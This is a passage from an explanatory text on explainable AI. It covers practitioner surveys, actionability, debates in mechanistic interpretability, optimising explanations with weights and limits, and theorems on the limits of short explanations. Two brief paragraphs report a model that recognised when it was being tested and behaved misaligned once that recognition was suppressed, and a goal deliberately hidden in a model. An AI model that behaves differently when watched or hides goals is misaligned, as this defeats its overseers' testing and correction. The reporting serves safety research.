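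The sample also matches the argument only loosely. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize post-hoc methods, but only about a quarter of the papers were mainly about post-hoc explanation, while half were about models interpretable by design. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. When they asked the same questions about 2025 papers from one computer-vision and one language-processing conference, about 20% reported user studies and 4% or less gave formal definitions.

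In the other survey, 34 researchers and practitioners described a recent project in which they had used explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same share said they had trouble explaining the results to end users. More than half had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. Nearly a quarter had not checked whether the explanations were correct. Most of that group assumed they were because they matched what the respondents expected, a habit Herman warned about.

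The 44.1% is only 15 people. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%, and this sample was not random. Academics made up 71% of respondents, and people who like explanations may have been more willing to reply. Three-quarters said the explanations had helped them at least moderately, but Moshkovitz and colleagues note that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

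The answers complicate the diagnosis in one respect, because respondents did have goals. On average, they picked nearly two each from a list of understanding data, enhancing trust, debugging and complying with regulations. But many had no way to tell whether the explanation had achieved the goal. People therefore seem to find it easy to name a purpose but skip testing whether the explanation meets it.

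### Could the goals emerge later?

Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections. One is that the field is too young for foundations. If many current methods are broken or misleading, researchers would do better to replace them than to refine them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations need not mean theorems about today's methods. Clear goals and tests would also apply to future methods, and would help researchers decide which current ones to discard.

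Another objection is that informal methods give practitioners something useful now, while theory may take years. The paper calls this shortsighted and predicts that solid principles will reduce the effort wasted on dead ends. That prediction may be right, but most of the 34 practitioners said they were already benefiting.

The last objection is that deep learning worked long before anyone had a theory of it, so agreement about explanations might also come from trial and error. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions got measurably better on shared benchmarks. Explanation research has no such signal, so more methods would only add to the confusion. This answer is good but supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Image recognition improved without an agreed definition of seeing, so a shared test for each use of explanations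 might help as much as a shared definition.

### Actionability as the test

In May 2026, Orgad and colleagues proposed one such test for the whole field, which is whether work on explaining models leads to decisions that serve some purpose beyond explaining models. They grade this on two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers specify the action, from "could inform safety research" to full implementation details. *Validation* is how much evidence shows that the action works.

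Early research on how language models store facts ranks low on both dimensions because it recommended no particular action. Later researchers built on it to change individual facts inside a model and measured the results, so their work ranks high on both. The dimensions also separate answers that sound equally helpful to the refused applicant. "Low income" and "Keep your account open for another year" both suggest a concrete step, but only the second works when tested on the model.

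Orgad and colleagues also object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". A developer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests could reword its instructions, so a method that manipulates the model's internals should have to work better than rewording. The standard is hard to meet. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

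Actionability is still an incomplete goal until someone specifies who will act and to what end. It can also lead people to undervalue good news. If an audit finds nothing wrong and the lender would have kept using the model anyway, the audit changes no decision, even though people learn something worth knowing from it. The authors accept that exploratory work has value without immediate use, and ask only that researchers keep track of what it makes possible.

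### Does understanding need a use?

Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks, has had its own dispute about goals. In late 2025, a Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Its projects now aim at a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make very capable AI safe, and the team measures progress towards it with a "proxy task" on today's models.

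The team had learned this from sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a network's internal activity into separate, recognisable features. It spent much of 2024 judging them by how few features they used and how closely those features reconstructed the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much that mattered. The team learned far more by trying the features on specific tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on them would work better on unfamiliar data, and this mostly proved false. But the features were useful for discovering unexpected things, such as a goal that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

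Its main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, but it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity linked to that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The most effective pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers knew what they needed to find out, although they understood little of what was going on inside the model.

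Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends full understanding as the aim. Gao compares it to using a debugger to see what a program is doing instead of guessing from a few printed messages. A fix that nobody understands may stop working without warning on future AI, which will probably differ greatly from today's. Gao also argues that ambitious research can get feedback. Researchers can disable everything outside the small part of a network that supposedly produces a behaviour and see whether the behaviour survives.

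Gao sees rapid progress on this kind of test. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each containing 64 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in models it trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests. One commenter replied that no human could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The commenter added that if the aim is reduced to more reliable answers, it is hard to see how it still differs from the pragmatic approach.

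*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) argues from the history of Venetian glass. Glassmakers around 1600 ground lenses for spectacles, and Galileo won over the Venetian senate with a telescope that could spot distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky for no practical reason and found the moons of Jupiter. When a reader objected that Galileo had been pursuing the great questions of the time, Bau agreed and revised the text to mention the debate over whether the Earth orbits the Sun.

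The two sides therefore disagree less about having a goal than about how soon it must produce results. DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts understanding as a goal if it yields predictions that someone can check. It suggests looking for such a check after about two weeks of free exploration, and admits that this might miss some breakthroughs. Scientists can reasonably argue about that timing, but someone who builds an explainer for loan applicants doesn't have that freedom, because the applicants need to know what to do now.

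### From principle to procedure

In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) turn the goal-first view into a design process in which the designer works out who needs the explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it. In their worked example, a hospital model predicts that a heart patient is likely to be readmitted within 30 days. The clinician has little time and must decide whether to intervene, so the designer chooses SHAP scores and shows them as a ranked bar chart. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues point out that this design leaves out the patient, whom the decision affects most.

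Their questions combine naturally with Moshkovitz and colleagues' demand for a test and the DeepMind team's rule of trying simple methods first:

1. Name the user and the decision that the user faces.
2. Say what needs explaining: one output, the whole model, or the facts behind the output.
3. Define success as a result that might not happen, and measure how well users do without the explanation.
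4. List the properties the task requires and those that can give way.
5. Try the simplest method that could work, and move to a complicated one only if it fails.
6. Test the explanation on its users, and tell them what it is not for.

A careless choice does the most damage at the third step, because users' approval is the easiest result to measure and, as Herman warned, is misleading. Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI*, imagine a faulty self-driving car that stops whenever it rains, and an explainer that attributes the stops to a red light because users prefer that answer. The fourth step relies on experiments that test which properties help with which task, and a designer who needs several properties may have to trade them off.

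The case of the refused 23-year-old shows how much the results can differ. Suppose the designer can run the lender's model but cannot read its two rules, and the lender's policy forbids refusing people for being young.

| | Audit | Recourse |
|---|---|---|
| User and decision | An auditor, who must report whether the model breaks the policy | The applicant, who must decide what to do before reapplying |
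| What needs explaining | The whole model | One refusal and the quickest way past it |
| Success | The auditor can tell when age alone would change a decision, and is right at least 95% of the time | Applicants who follow the advice get the loan, and get it sooner than those without advice |
| Required properties | Faithfulness across all kinds of applicant | Steps the applicant can take, and a correct prediction of the new decision |
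| What can give way | Brevity | Coverage of other applicants |

A simple method for the audit is to rerun each past application at every age from 18 to 80. Suppose there are 1,000 applications, and 150 of them combine a debt ratio of 0.4 or less with an account under two years old. The model refused the 60 of these from people under 25 and approved the 90 from people 25 or older. The reruns show that changing the age can change all 150 of these decisions, always at 25, and none of the other 850. A decision tree fitted to the results shows the auditor that, among people with acceptable debts and a new account, the model refuses everyone under 25 and approves everyone else.

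For recourse, the explainer can increase the applicant's age and the account's age together, one month at a time, and rerun the model until it approves the loan, which happens after 12 months. The explainer then varies the factors the applicant controls and finds that the model would still reject the application at that point if the debt ratio rose above 0.4. The resulting advice is to keep the account open for another 12 months, keep debts at or below 40% of assets, and then reapply.

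The condition about debts played no part in the refusal, so a faithful explanation of the refusal would leave it out. An applicant who had only that explanation might borrow money for a car, wait the full year and be refused again. The advice would be useless to the auditor, because all 60 young applicants could receive letters that told them how long to wait but didn't mention age. An applicant who read the auditor's report would still have to work out when to reapply. The lender should therefore follow the sixth step and tell the applicant that the letter is advice on getting the loan, and that anyone who wants to challenge the refusal should ask for the reasons behind it.

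## Balancing several goals with weights and limits

A designer who doesn't want to pick a single primary goal can write each goal as a *loss*, a number that falls as the explanation improves on that goal, and have a program find the explanation with the lowest weighted total. Increasing the weight on size gives a shorter explanation. LIME does this in a small way by minimising the surrogate's error plus a weight, λ (lambda), times the surrogate's complexity. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defined losses for three properties but optimised them one at a time, and left combining them to later researchers.

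### One name, several formulas

Subhash and colleagues at Harvard collected the formulas that researchers use to measure explanations and sorted almost all of them under four properties: faithfulness, complexity (the opposite of simplicity), robustness and homogeneity. *Robustness* is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, which matters because people assume that an explanation of one case also holds for similar cases. *Homogeneity* is whether explanations are equally good, usually equally faithful, for different groups of people.

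Different formulas for faithfulness can disagree. The usual deletion test replaces the listed features with baseline values and detects those that don't belong in the explanation. The reverse test replaces all the other features and checks that the output stays the same, so it detects features missing from the explanation.

Suppose the explanation for refusing the 23-year-old is "short history", and the baseline is a 50-year-old with ten years of history and the same debt ratio. Changing the 23-year-old's history to ten years turns the refusal into an approval, so the explanation passes the first test. Keeping the one-year history and changing the age to 50 also produces an approval, so the explanation fails the second test. A paper that reported only one of these results could call the explanation faithful or unfaithful, depending on which one it reported.

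Complexity also has no settled definition. Suppose one explanation gives three features the scores (0.5, 0.5, 0) and another gives them (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The first is simpler if complexity is the number of features with nonzero scores, and they tie if it is the sum of the scores. The second is simpler if complexity is entropy, which measures how evenly the total is spread (0.69 for the first and 0.39 for the second). Robustness formulas differ in whether they use the average change or the worst one, so an explanation that is steady almost everywhere but flips at one point can do well on an average and badly on a worst-case measure.

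### Property Optimized Explanations

Doshi-Velez's group then built an explainer around such formulas. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, call their method Property Optimized Explanations, or POE. It is a form of feature attribution, and it looks for the scores that minimise

λ₁ × faithfulness loss + λ₂ × robustness loss + λ₃ × smoothness loss + λ₄ × complexity loss.

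The user sets the four weights. The losses are as follows:

- **Faithfulness:** the squared distance between the scores and the model's *gradient*, which lists how fast the output changes as each feature increases slightly.
- **Robustness:** the squared difference between the explanations of two inputs, added up over pairs of inputs, with similar pairs counting for more.
- **Smoothness:** the squared difference between the scores of similar features within one explanation, such as neighbouring pixels in an image.
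- **Complexity:** the sum of the scores, ignoring minus signs. This is the L1 penalty, which is easier to minimise than the number of features.

Tadesse and colleagues chose these four because they conflict. For example, the faithfulness loss is zero only when the explanation equals the gradient at every input, and the robustness loss is zero only when the explanation is the same at every input. Both losses can be zero only if the gradient is constant, and a smooth function with a constant gradient is linear.

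Linearity is necessary but not sufficient for all four losses to reach their minimum together. The function 3 × debt + 1 × rent has the same gradient, (3, 1), everywhere, but its complexity loss is 4 per input, and lowering that loss moves the scores away from the gradient. All four losses can reach their minimum together only if the gradient is zero.

The gradient of the lender's two-rule model is zero almost everywhere, for the same reason that LIME gave every feature a weight of zero when its copies stayed close to the applicant. An explanation consisting of three zeros therefore gets a perfect mark for faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and simplicity, but gives the applicant no information. Gradient matching suits models whose output varies continuously, such as a probability of default. POE can also use a different faithfulness loss, which compares the model's output with the prediction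 that the scores imply.

The robustness loss makes the search difficult because the best explanation of one input depends on the explanations of its neighbours, which depend in turn on the explanations of their own neighbours. If the user knows in advance which inputs need explaining, a standard solver can find all the scores together. If the inputs arrive one at a time, the explainer needs a rule that covers every possible input.

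Tadesse and colleagues found that rule by showing that, without the complexity loss, the problem is equivalent to *Gaussian process regression*, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from scattered, noisy measurements. Here the unknown function assigns an explanation to each input, and the measurements are the model's gradients at a sample of inputs. The method assumes that similar inputs have similar explanations. A larger robustness weight strengthens that assumption, so the method smooths out more of the variation in the gradients. With enough sampled inputs, the most probable function is also the one with the lowest weighted loss. In tests that included an image classifier and up to 1,000 sampled images, the results quickly approached those from solving for all the inputs together.

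### Other ways to make the same trade

Tadesse and colleagues compared POE with four other explainers, mostly on simple mathematical functions of three features. For most of the functions, only POE covered the whole range of best compromises between faithfulness and robustness.

SmoothGrad makes many noisy copies of an input and averages their gradients. Adding more noise is supposed to make the explanations more robust but less faithful, but on a cubic function it only made them less faithful. The gradient of *x*³ is 3*x*², and averaging it over noise with standard deviation δ gives 3*x*² + 3δ². Every explanation shifts by the same amount, so they differ from one another as much as before and are all further from the gradient. With an exponential function, the noise multiplies every explanation by the same factor, about 1.65 when δ is 1. This makes the explanations less faithful and also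 less robust, because they move further apart. Changing how much LIME's altered copies may differ from the input could also reduce both faithfulness and robustness.

AGG, from Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, blends explanations that other methods have produced. Its weights apply to the ingredients, and it picks the blend with the lowest loss. Decker and colleagues proved that

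loss of the blend = weighted average of the ingredients' losses − a term for how much the ingredients disagree.

The best blend is therefore at least as good as the best single method, and combining diverse methods helps. On the image classifier ResNet18, the best of seven methods had a faithfulness loss of 2.92. A blend tuned for faithfulness reduced this to 2.60, one tuned for robustness had 2.96, and one tuned for both had 2.73. But a blend can't score a feature outside the range of its methods' scores, so if every method scores a feature between 2 and 3, no blend can score it 1.

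*Multi-objective Feature Attribution Explanation For Explainable Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents MOFAE, a method that needs no weights. It produces a varied set of explanations, each with a different compromise between faithfulness, sensitivity (the opposite of robustness) and complexity. On eight datasets, it found explanations that did better on these measures than those of six other methods. Tadesse and colleagues object that the search is partly random, so a user can't aim for a particular compromise, and that it sometimes leaves large gaps. This is a drawback for users who know which compromise they want, but others may prefer to look at several explanations before choosing.

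POE was also fast on small problems. It took less than 0.01 seconds per setting, compared with 0.13 seconds for LIME, 0.39 for SmoothGrad, 33 for AGG and 41 for MOFAE. It slows down on larger inputs such as images.

The comparison favours POE because it measures every explainer by the losses that POE minimises. It shows that the weights work as intended, unlike SmoothGrad's noise setting. No users took part, so it doesn't show that anyone understands a model better. Changing the weights can also change which feature an explanation ranks as most important. On a cubic function, explanations made with the trade-off setting at 0.1 and at 0.9 agreed on the top feature only 78% of the time.

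### What a weight does to an explanation

A small example shows what happens when someone turns up one weight. Suppose another lender's model outputs a risk score, and for one applicant its gradient is 3 for debts, 1 for missed payments and 0.4 for rent. The explainer minimises

squared error + λ × sum of absolute scores,

where the error is the distance from the gradient. Lowering a score by *t* adds *t*² to the error and saves λ*t*, so the best reduction is λ/2. Every score therefore falls by λ/2 and stops if it reaches zero.

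| λ | Debts | Missed payments | Rent | Squared error | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.66 | 3.0 |
| 2.4 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 | 1.8 |

None of these three explanations beats another on both size and error. The scores (2, 1, 0), however, have a size of 3.0 and an error of 1.16, which makes them a worse choice than the middle row for anyone who cares only about size and error. An explanation is *Pareto optimal* if no other is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. These explanations form the *Pareto front*. On this front, as *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) explains, no objective improves without another getting worse.

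Going from the first row to the second reduces the size by 1.4 and adds 0.66 to the error. Going from the second to the third reduces the size by only 1.2 and adds 1.94 to the error. A user who sees the whole front can stop where further reductions in size start to add too much error. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) therefore proposes exploring the front instead of optimising a single weighted combination. *Comparables XAI* (2026), which explains estimates such as house prices by adjusting the prices of similar examples, found that raising the weights on simplicity and similar goals made the explanations less faithful. Sometimes, though, those goals improved a lot with only a slight loss of faithfulness.

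The front depends on the formula for simplicity, though. If simplicity means the number of features, the second and third rows are no longer on the front. The scores (3, 1, 0) use two features, like the second row, but have an error of only 0.16, while (3, 0, 0) uses one and has an error of 1.16, less than half that of the third row. The L1 penalty can't produce either set of scores, because it shrinks the scores it keeps as well as removing small ones. A reader who takes 1.8 as the effect of debts would underestimate it by 40% and couldn't tell this from the explanation.

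### Limits instead of weights

A designer can get (3, 1, 0) by asking for the most faithful explanation with at most two features. This limit sets how much simplicity is enough, and every remaining choice then serves faithfulness. It expresses a primary goal mathematically. The audit of the lender's model set a similar limit by requiring the auditor to be right at least 95% of the time, even if that meant less brevity.

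The limit can also apply to faithfulness. Subhash and colleagues describe a measure called effective complexity, which is the smallest number of features that keeps the error below a chosen tolerance. They also recommend making explanations as robust as possible, provided they meet a minimum level of faithfulness. Without that minimum, the most robust explanation is one that never changes, whatever the model does.

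Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, give the example of a model that approves a loan. A rule that guarantees approval would need six conditions, including account age, citizenship and employment. With a limit of two conditions, the explanation might be that the applicant has a high enough income and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%. If the explanation's error is 0.02, the model still refuses 2% of applicants who meet both conditions. A loan officer can judge whether 2% is acceptable much more easily than whether λ should be 1 or 2.4.

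The limit doesn't make the search easy. For neural networks, finding the best explanation of this kind is beyond any practical exact method, so Koriche and colleagues minimise a more convenient error and prove that the error they care about is at most

(1 + e^−σ)^*k* times as large,

where *k* is the maximum number of features and σ sets how closely the test cases cluster around the applicant. With three features, the factor is 8 if the cases are spread evenly over all possibilities (σ = 0), but about 1.5 if σ is 2. The guarantee is therefore much better for explanations that claim to hold only near the applicant. Koriche and colleagues also require the explanation to reproduce the model's exact output for the case at hand. In their tests, LIME kept to the limit on features but missed that output, and another explainer, MAPLE, consistently used too many features.

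A limit can select some explanations that no weight can. Suppose two features matter only in combination, like age and account history in the two-rule model, so that the error is 10 with neither, 9 with one and 0 with both. If each feature adds a penalty of λ, the totals are 10, 9 + λ and 2λ. The explanation with one feature has the lowest total only if λ is both below 1 and above 9, so no weight will select it. That is no loss here, since an explanation with an error of 9 is hardly worth having, but a designer with room for only one feature would need a limit to get it.

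Someone still has to choose how many features to allow. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) measured how well several kinds of surrogate matched a model on five datasets as the number of features grew. For one kind, the match peaked early and then worsened as more features were added. Surrogates built with an L1 penalty were erratic at low limits, where they either picked the most informative feature or did little better than chance. The theorems on simplicity address the separate question of how faithful a short explanation can be.

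A designer can combine weights and limits. In *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026) explain models that classify networks, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. Each explanation is a connected piece of the network with a fixed maximum number of links. Within that limit, users set weights for faithfulness, stability and the presence of familiar patterns.

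### What the weights leave open

Weights have no natural unit. In the risk example, the gradient for rent was 0.4. If that is per hundred dollars a month, it is 4 per thousand dollars. With λ at 2.4, this change of unit moves the scores from (1.8, 0, 0) to (1.8, 0, 2.8), so rent goes from absent to most important, although the model and the applicant are the same. A limit of one feature has the same problem, because after the change of unit the program would keep rent and drop debts. Putting all features on a common scale avoids this dependence on units, but the choice of scale still affects the result.

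The losses need a common scale too. AGG's default setting gives faithfulness and robustness equal weight. In Decker and colleagues' separate tests of the two properties, that setting produced a faithfulness loss of 2.73 and a robustness loss of 0.43 on ResNet18, but 0.47 and 0.54 on another image classifier, MobileNetV2. Equal weights can therefore balance the two properties quite differently on different models. Verma and colleagues rescale their measures for each dataset, which helps, but they compute stability partly from the other two measures, so raising the stability weight may also affect those.

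Some goals are hard to weight because they have no agreed formula. Subhash and colleagues deliberately leave out plausibility and convincingness, and they say that only user studies can truly measure properties such as whether an explanation encourages appropriate reliance. A program can check whether advice would get a loan approved, but not whether a particular applicant could follow it. Verma and colleagues give a formula for familiarity, but it relies on a library of patterns that the user supplies, so the same explanation can score differently for two users. Designers may optimise only the goals that have formulas and treat the result as the best explanation overall.

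A program can learn the weights from the user's choices. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) does this for puzzles such as sudoku, where a solver can explain the next step in many ways and people don't always prefer the shortest. Puzzles are a favourable case because every candidate explanation is a valid deduction, whichever one the user prefers. With a lender's model, a user who keeps choosing the more comfortable explanation teaches the program to give faithfulness less weight, which is the bias Herman warned about. A limit on the error would restrict that bias.

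The other way is to derive the weights from the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite experiments in which people audited models better with faithful explanations, even complex ones, and answered what-if questions better with robust ones. Like Buchholz, they treat explanations as means to an end, and someone must specify that end before the weights in their method mean anything. To that extent, their method applies the goal-first view rather than replacing it. The two approaches differ when one explanation has to serve several people. A weighted sum will always return a compromise between the auditor and the applicant, even if it is too short for the auditor and too long for the applicant. With a limit for each of them, the search can find no explanation that meets both limits, and the designer then knows to write two.

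## Must a simple explanation misdescribe the model?

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an explanation's interpretability, which is whether people can understand it, from its completeness, which is how accurately it describes what the system does. A more complete explanation lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. The two qualities conflict because a list of every operation and number in a neural network is complete but unreadable, while the descriptions people follow most easily are often little help in predicting what it will do. The paper therefore recommends that researchers judge an explainer along the whole curve from its most readable explanation to its most complete one.

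### Counting the errors

The lender's two-rule model is small enough to work out part of that curve by hand. The table compares the model with two explanations shorter than its full rule, for a new group of 1,000 applicants. "High debt" means a debt ratio above 0.4, and "short history" means an account under two years old.

| Applicants | Number | Model's output | "High debt or short history" | "High debt" |
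|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 200 | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Lower debt, short history, under 25 | 60 | Refusal | Refusal | Approval |
| Lower debt, short history, 25 or older | 40 | Approval | Refusal | Approval |
| Lower debt, long history | 700 | Approval | Approval | Approval |
| Match with the model | 1,000 | 100% | 96% | 94% |

The full rule matches the model on every applicant. Dropping the age condition lowers agreement to 96%, and dropping account history as well lowers it to 94%. The two shorter rules differ more than these figures suggest, because "high debt" alone is wrong about all 60 people whom the model refused through the age clause. Neither shorter rule includes age, so an auditor who settled for 96% would not learn that age decides the outcome for everyone with lower debt and a new account.

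The percentages also depend on how people read the rules. "High debt leads to refusal" is true of all 200 people it describes. It is wrong about the other 60 only if the reader adds "and everyone else gets the loan", an assumption built into the matching score. But "A short history leads to refusal" is false for 40 of the 100 people with lower debt and a short history. So only the rule with the higher score contains a false statement. An explanation can leave things out without misdescribing the model, as long as the reader knows which cases it covers.

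In this case a simple explanation can be complete, because the full rule fits in a sentence. That would still be true if the lender had trained a network with a million weights that made exactly the same decisions. Whether a simple explanation can be complete depends less on the size of the model than on the length of the shortest complete description of its behaviour.

### The shortest complete description

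Theorists measure that length by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes a function or prints a text. The text "01" repeated a million times has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. The results of two million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two. But no general method can calculate the complexity, because finding a short program does not prove that no shorter one exists.

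Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to ask how accurate a short explanation can be. An explanation here is a function that takes the same inputs as the model and tries to produce the same outputs. For a model *f*, the explanation error function is

ε(*k*) = the lowest error of any explanation with a complexity of at most *k* bits.

The error can be the average over all cases or the largest error on any single case. Allowing a longer explanation never raises the lowest possible error, which reaches zero once *k* equals the model's complexity. The lender's rules give a rough version of this curve if we count conditions instead of bits. Predicting approval for everyone is wrong for 26% of applicants, and the rules with one, two and three conditions are wrong for 6%, 4% and none.

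Rao's main theorem is that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If a simpler explanation gave the same output as the model on every input, its program would also be a program for the model. That program would be shorter than the model's shortest program, which is impossible.

This argument is sound, but it doesn't show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong. A model could follow the lender's two rules except for 1,000 arbitrary exceptions among ten million possible applicants. Specifying the exceptions takes about 14,700 bits, so a complete description is far longer than the two rules. But the two rules alone match the model on 99.99% of the possible applicants.

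Other functions have no short explanation that is even roughly accurate. Suppose a model takes the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions as input, and a coin toss set its output for each of the roughly one million combinations. A counting argument shows that any explanation up to about 18% as long as the full list of outputs, or nearly 190,000 bits here, would get at least a quarter of them wrong. Rao states this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the list. That can't be right, because an explanation could list all but the last thousand outputs and guess the rest, with only about 500 errors. Trained models are not like this, since a model that predicts well on new cases must have found some regularity. How much of that regularity fits into a short explanation depends on the model.

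### Explaining one neighbourhood

The exceptions elsewhere may not matter to someone who wants to understand a single decision. Rao shows that, for a given length, the best explanation of a model's behaviour near one case is at least as accurate there as the best explanation of the whole model. This is because an explanation of the whole model also covers the cases near that one.

Rao makes a stronger claim about models whose output changes gradually. The length of a local explanation supposedly needs to grow only with the logarithm of *Lr*/δ, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the output can change, *r* is the radius of the neighbourhood and δ is the acceptable error. Suppose a risk score changes by at most 10 points per unit of distance and an error of one point is acceptable. Within a distance of 0.1 from the applicant, a single number describes every score well enough.

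For larger neighbourhoods, the proof divides the neighbourhood into small regions, each with its own number. With ten features and a distance of 1, that takes about ten billion regions. Rao argues that a short program could find the right region and return its number without listing them all. But the program has to store those numbers or generate them from a pattern, and an output that changes gradually need not follow one. The proof therefore supports the logarithmic claim only where one number is enough.

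A single number is also a poor explanation. The lender's model refuses everyone similar enough to the 23-year-old applicant, so a function that always returns "refusal" is a perfect local explanation by Rao's definition, but the applicant already knows they were refused.

### Does this make some regulations impossible?

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. Rao reasons that unrestricted models can be arbitrarily complex, while people can follow explanations only up to a certain length, so the explanations must contain errors. Governments would have to limit what models can do, tolerate some error, or give up on explanations that people can follow.

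The weak step in Rao's argument is the inference from some error to more than negligible error. Rao relies on a lower bound for the worst-case error. This bound is the smallest gap between any output of the model and a different possible output, and it does not grow as the model becomes more complex. For a yes-or-no decision, a single mistake counts as the largest possible error, even if the explanation is right about a billion other people. For a continuous score, the gap can be arbitrarily small, so the bound may be practically zero.

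The argument also relies on the mistaken assumption that capability requires complexity. A program that tries every line of play to the end would play perfect chess and could fit on a few pages, although no computer could finish running it. Some capable systems may need long descriptions, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

A more modest claim in the paper holds up. If a regulator limits both the length and the error of explanations, some models will have no explanation that meets both limits. Rules should therefore state how much error they tolerate, and Rao suggests stricter limits for riskier uses. Rao also suspects a contradiction in the European Union's AI Act, but the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, which does not require a short program that reproduces every output.

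### When the model's performance counts too

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extend this kind of argument to language models and image generators, whose outputs are partly random. They describe a "quadrilemma", four conditions that cannot all hold at once: the environment is complex, the AI performs well, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. Since interpretability is hard to define, they use shortness instead, because nobody can interpret an explanation too long to read.

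For an input *x*, let *y* be an output that occurs in the real environment, *Q*(*y*|*x*) the probability the model gives it, and *e* a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on *x*. Apart from logarithmic and constant terms, Suzuki and Wang prove that

average of −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) + average of (*L* × length of *e*) ≥ average of *C*(*y*|*x*).

- **−log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*)** is the *log loss*, which is low when the model gives the real output a high probability. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten.
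- ***L* × length of *e*** is the length of the explanation in bits, where *L* is the largest number of bits needed for one character (seven for basic English text). "Completely faithful" means that a fixed program can calculate from *e* the probability of every possible output, to any precision.
- ***C*(*y*|*x*)** is the conditional complexity of the output, the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when it receives *x*. Its average over real cases measures how complex the environment is.

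The proof uses the explanation as part of a program. A computer can use the explanation to calculate the probability of each output, then assign short codes to likely outputs and long codes to unlikely ones, as Morse code does with letters. The code for *y* takes about −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits. The explanation, the code and a fixed decoding program together produce *y* from *x*, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. The constant accounts for the length of the decoding program, and the logarithmic term accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

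For example, suppose an answer has a conditional complexity of 1,000 bits, and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁰. The log loss is 300 bits, so the explanation has to supply roughly the other 700. That is about 100 characters of English, which is short enough to read.

Suzuki and Wang consider much larger numbers. A model with seven billion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. Someone reading English day and night would get through about four billion bits a year, so reading that much would take 14 years. The weights are a completely faithful explanation that nobody can use. But a completely faithful explanation could be shorter than the weights, as the imaginary million-weight copy of the lender's model shows.

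The inequality is uninformative about the lender because every output is either "refusal" or "approval", and a tiny program can print either word. The right-hand side is therefore negligible for every applicant, however complex the lender's rules are. Rao's theorem does apply to such a model because it concerns the whole table of decisions rather than individual outputs.

Random outputs are another case where the inequality doesn't match its description in words. Suppose the environment produces sequences of 1,000 fair coin tosses, and the model gives every sequence the same probability. A typical sequence has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, so the environment is complex. No model could predict better, and "all sequences are equally likely" is a short and completely faithful explanation of this one. The inequality still holds because the log loss is also 1,000 bits, which counts as bad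 performance.

Language has some of this randomness too, since most questions have many acceptable answers. Suzuki and Wang argue that it is not true in general that log loss accounts for almost all the complexity, which would leave little for the explanation to supply. They concede that nobody can realistically calculate the complexity of a real environment, but they think it is high, because programs generated text poorly until language models became very large.

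They conclude that governments should assume explanations will always be incomplete, and that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. But they note that a lender can explain its decisions completely if it lets a simple surrogate make them, though its predictions may be worse.

### A program is not a reason

Neither theorem rules out an explanation that is right in 99.9% of cases. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they treat only complete faithfulness and leave limits on partly faithful explanations to future work. Rao's error function covers such explanations, but nobody can calculate it for a real model, and the general theorem guarantees only that the error is not zero.

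Both papers also define an explanation as something that can reproduce the model's outputs. A reason for a single refusal, such as "You are under 25 and your account is less than two years old", does not meet this definition, because it gives no output for a 40-year-old with a new account. The theorems therefore don't apply to it, and it can be short and entirely true because it makes no claim about anyone else's refusal.

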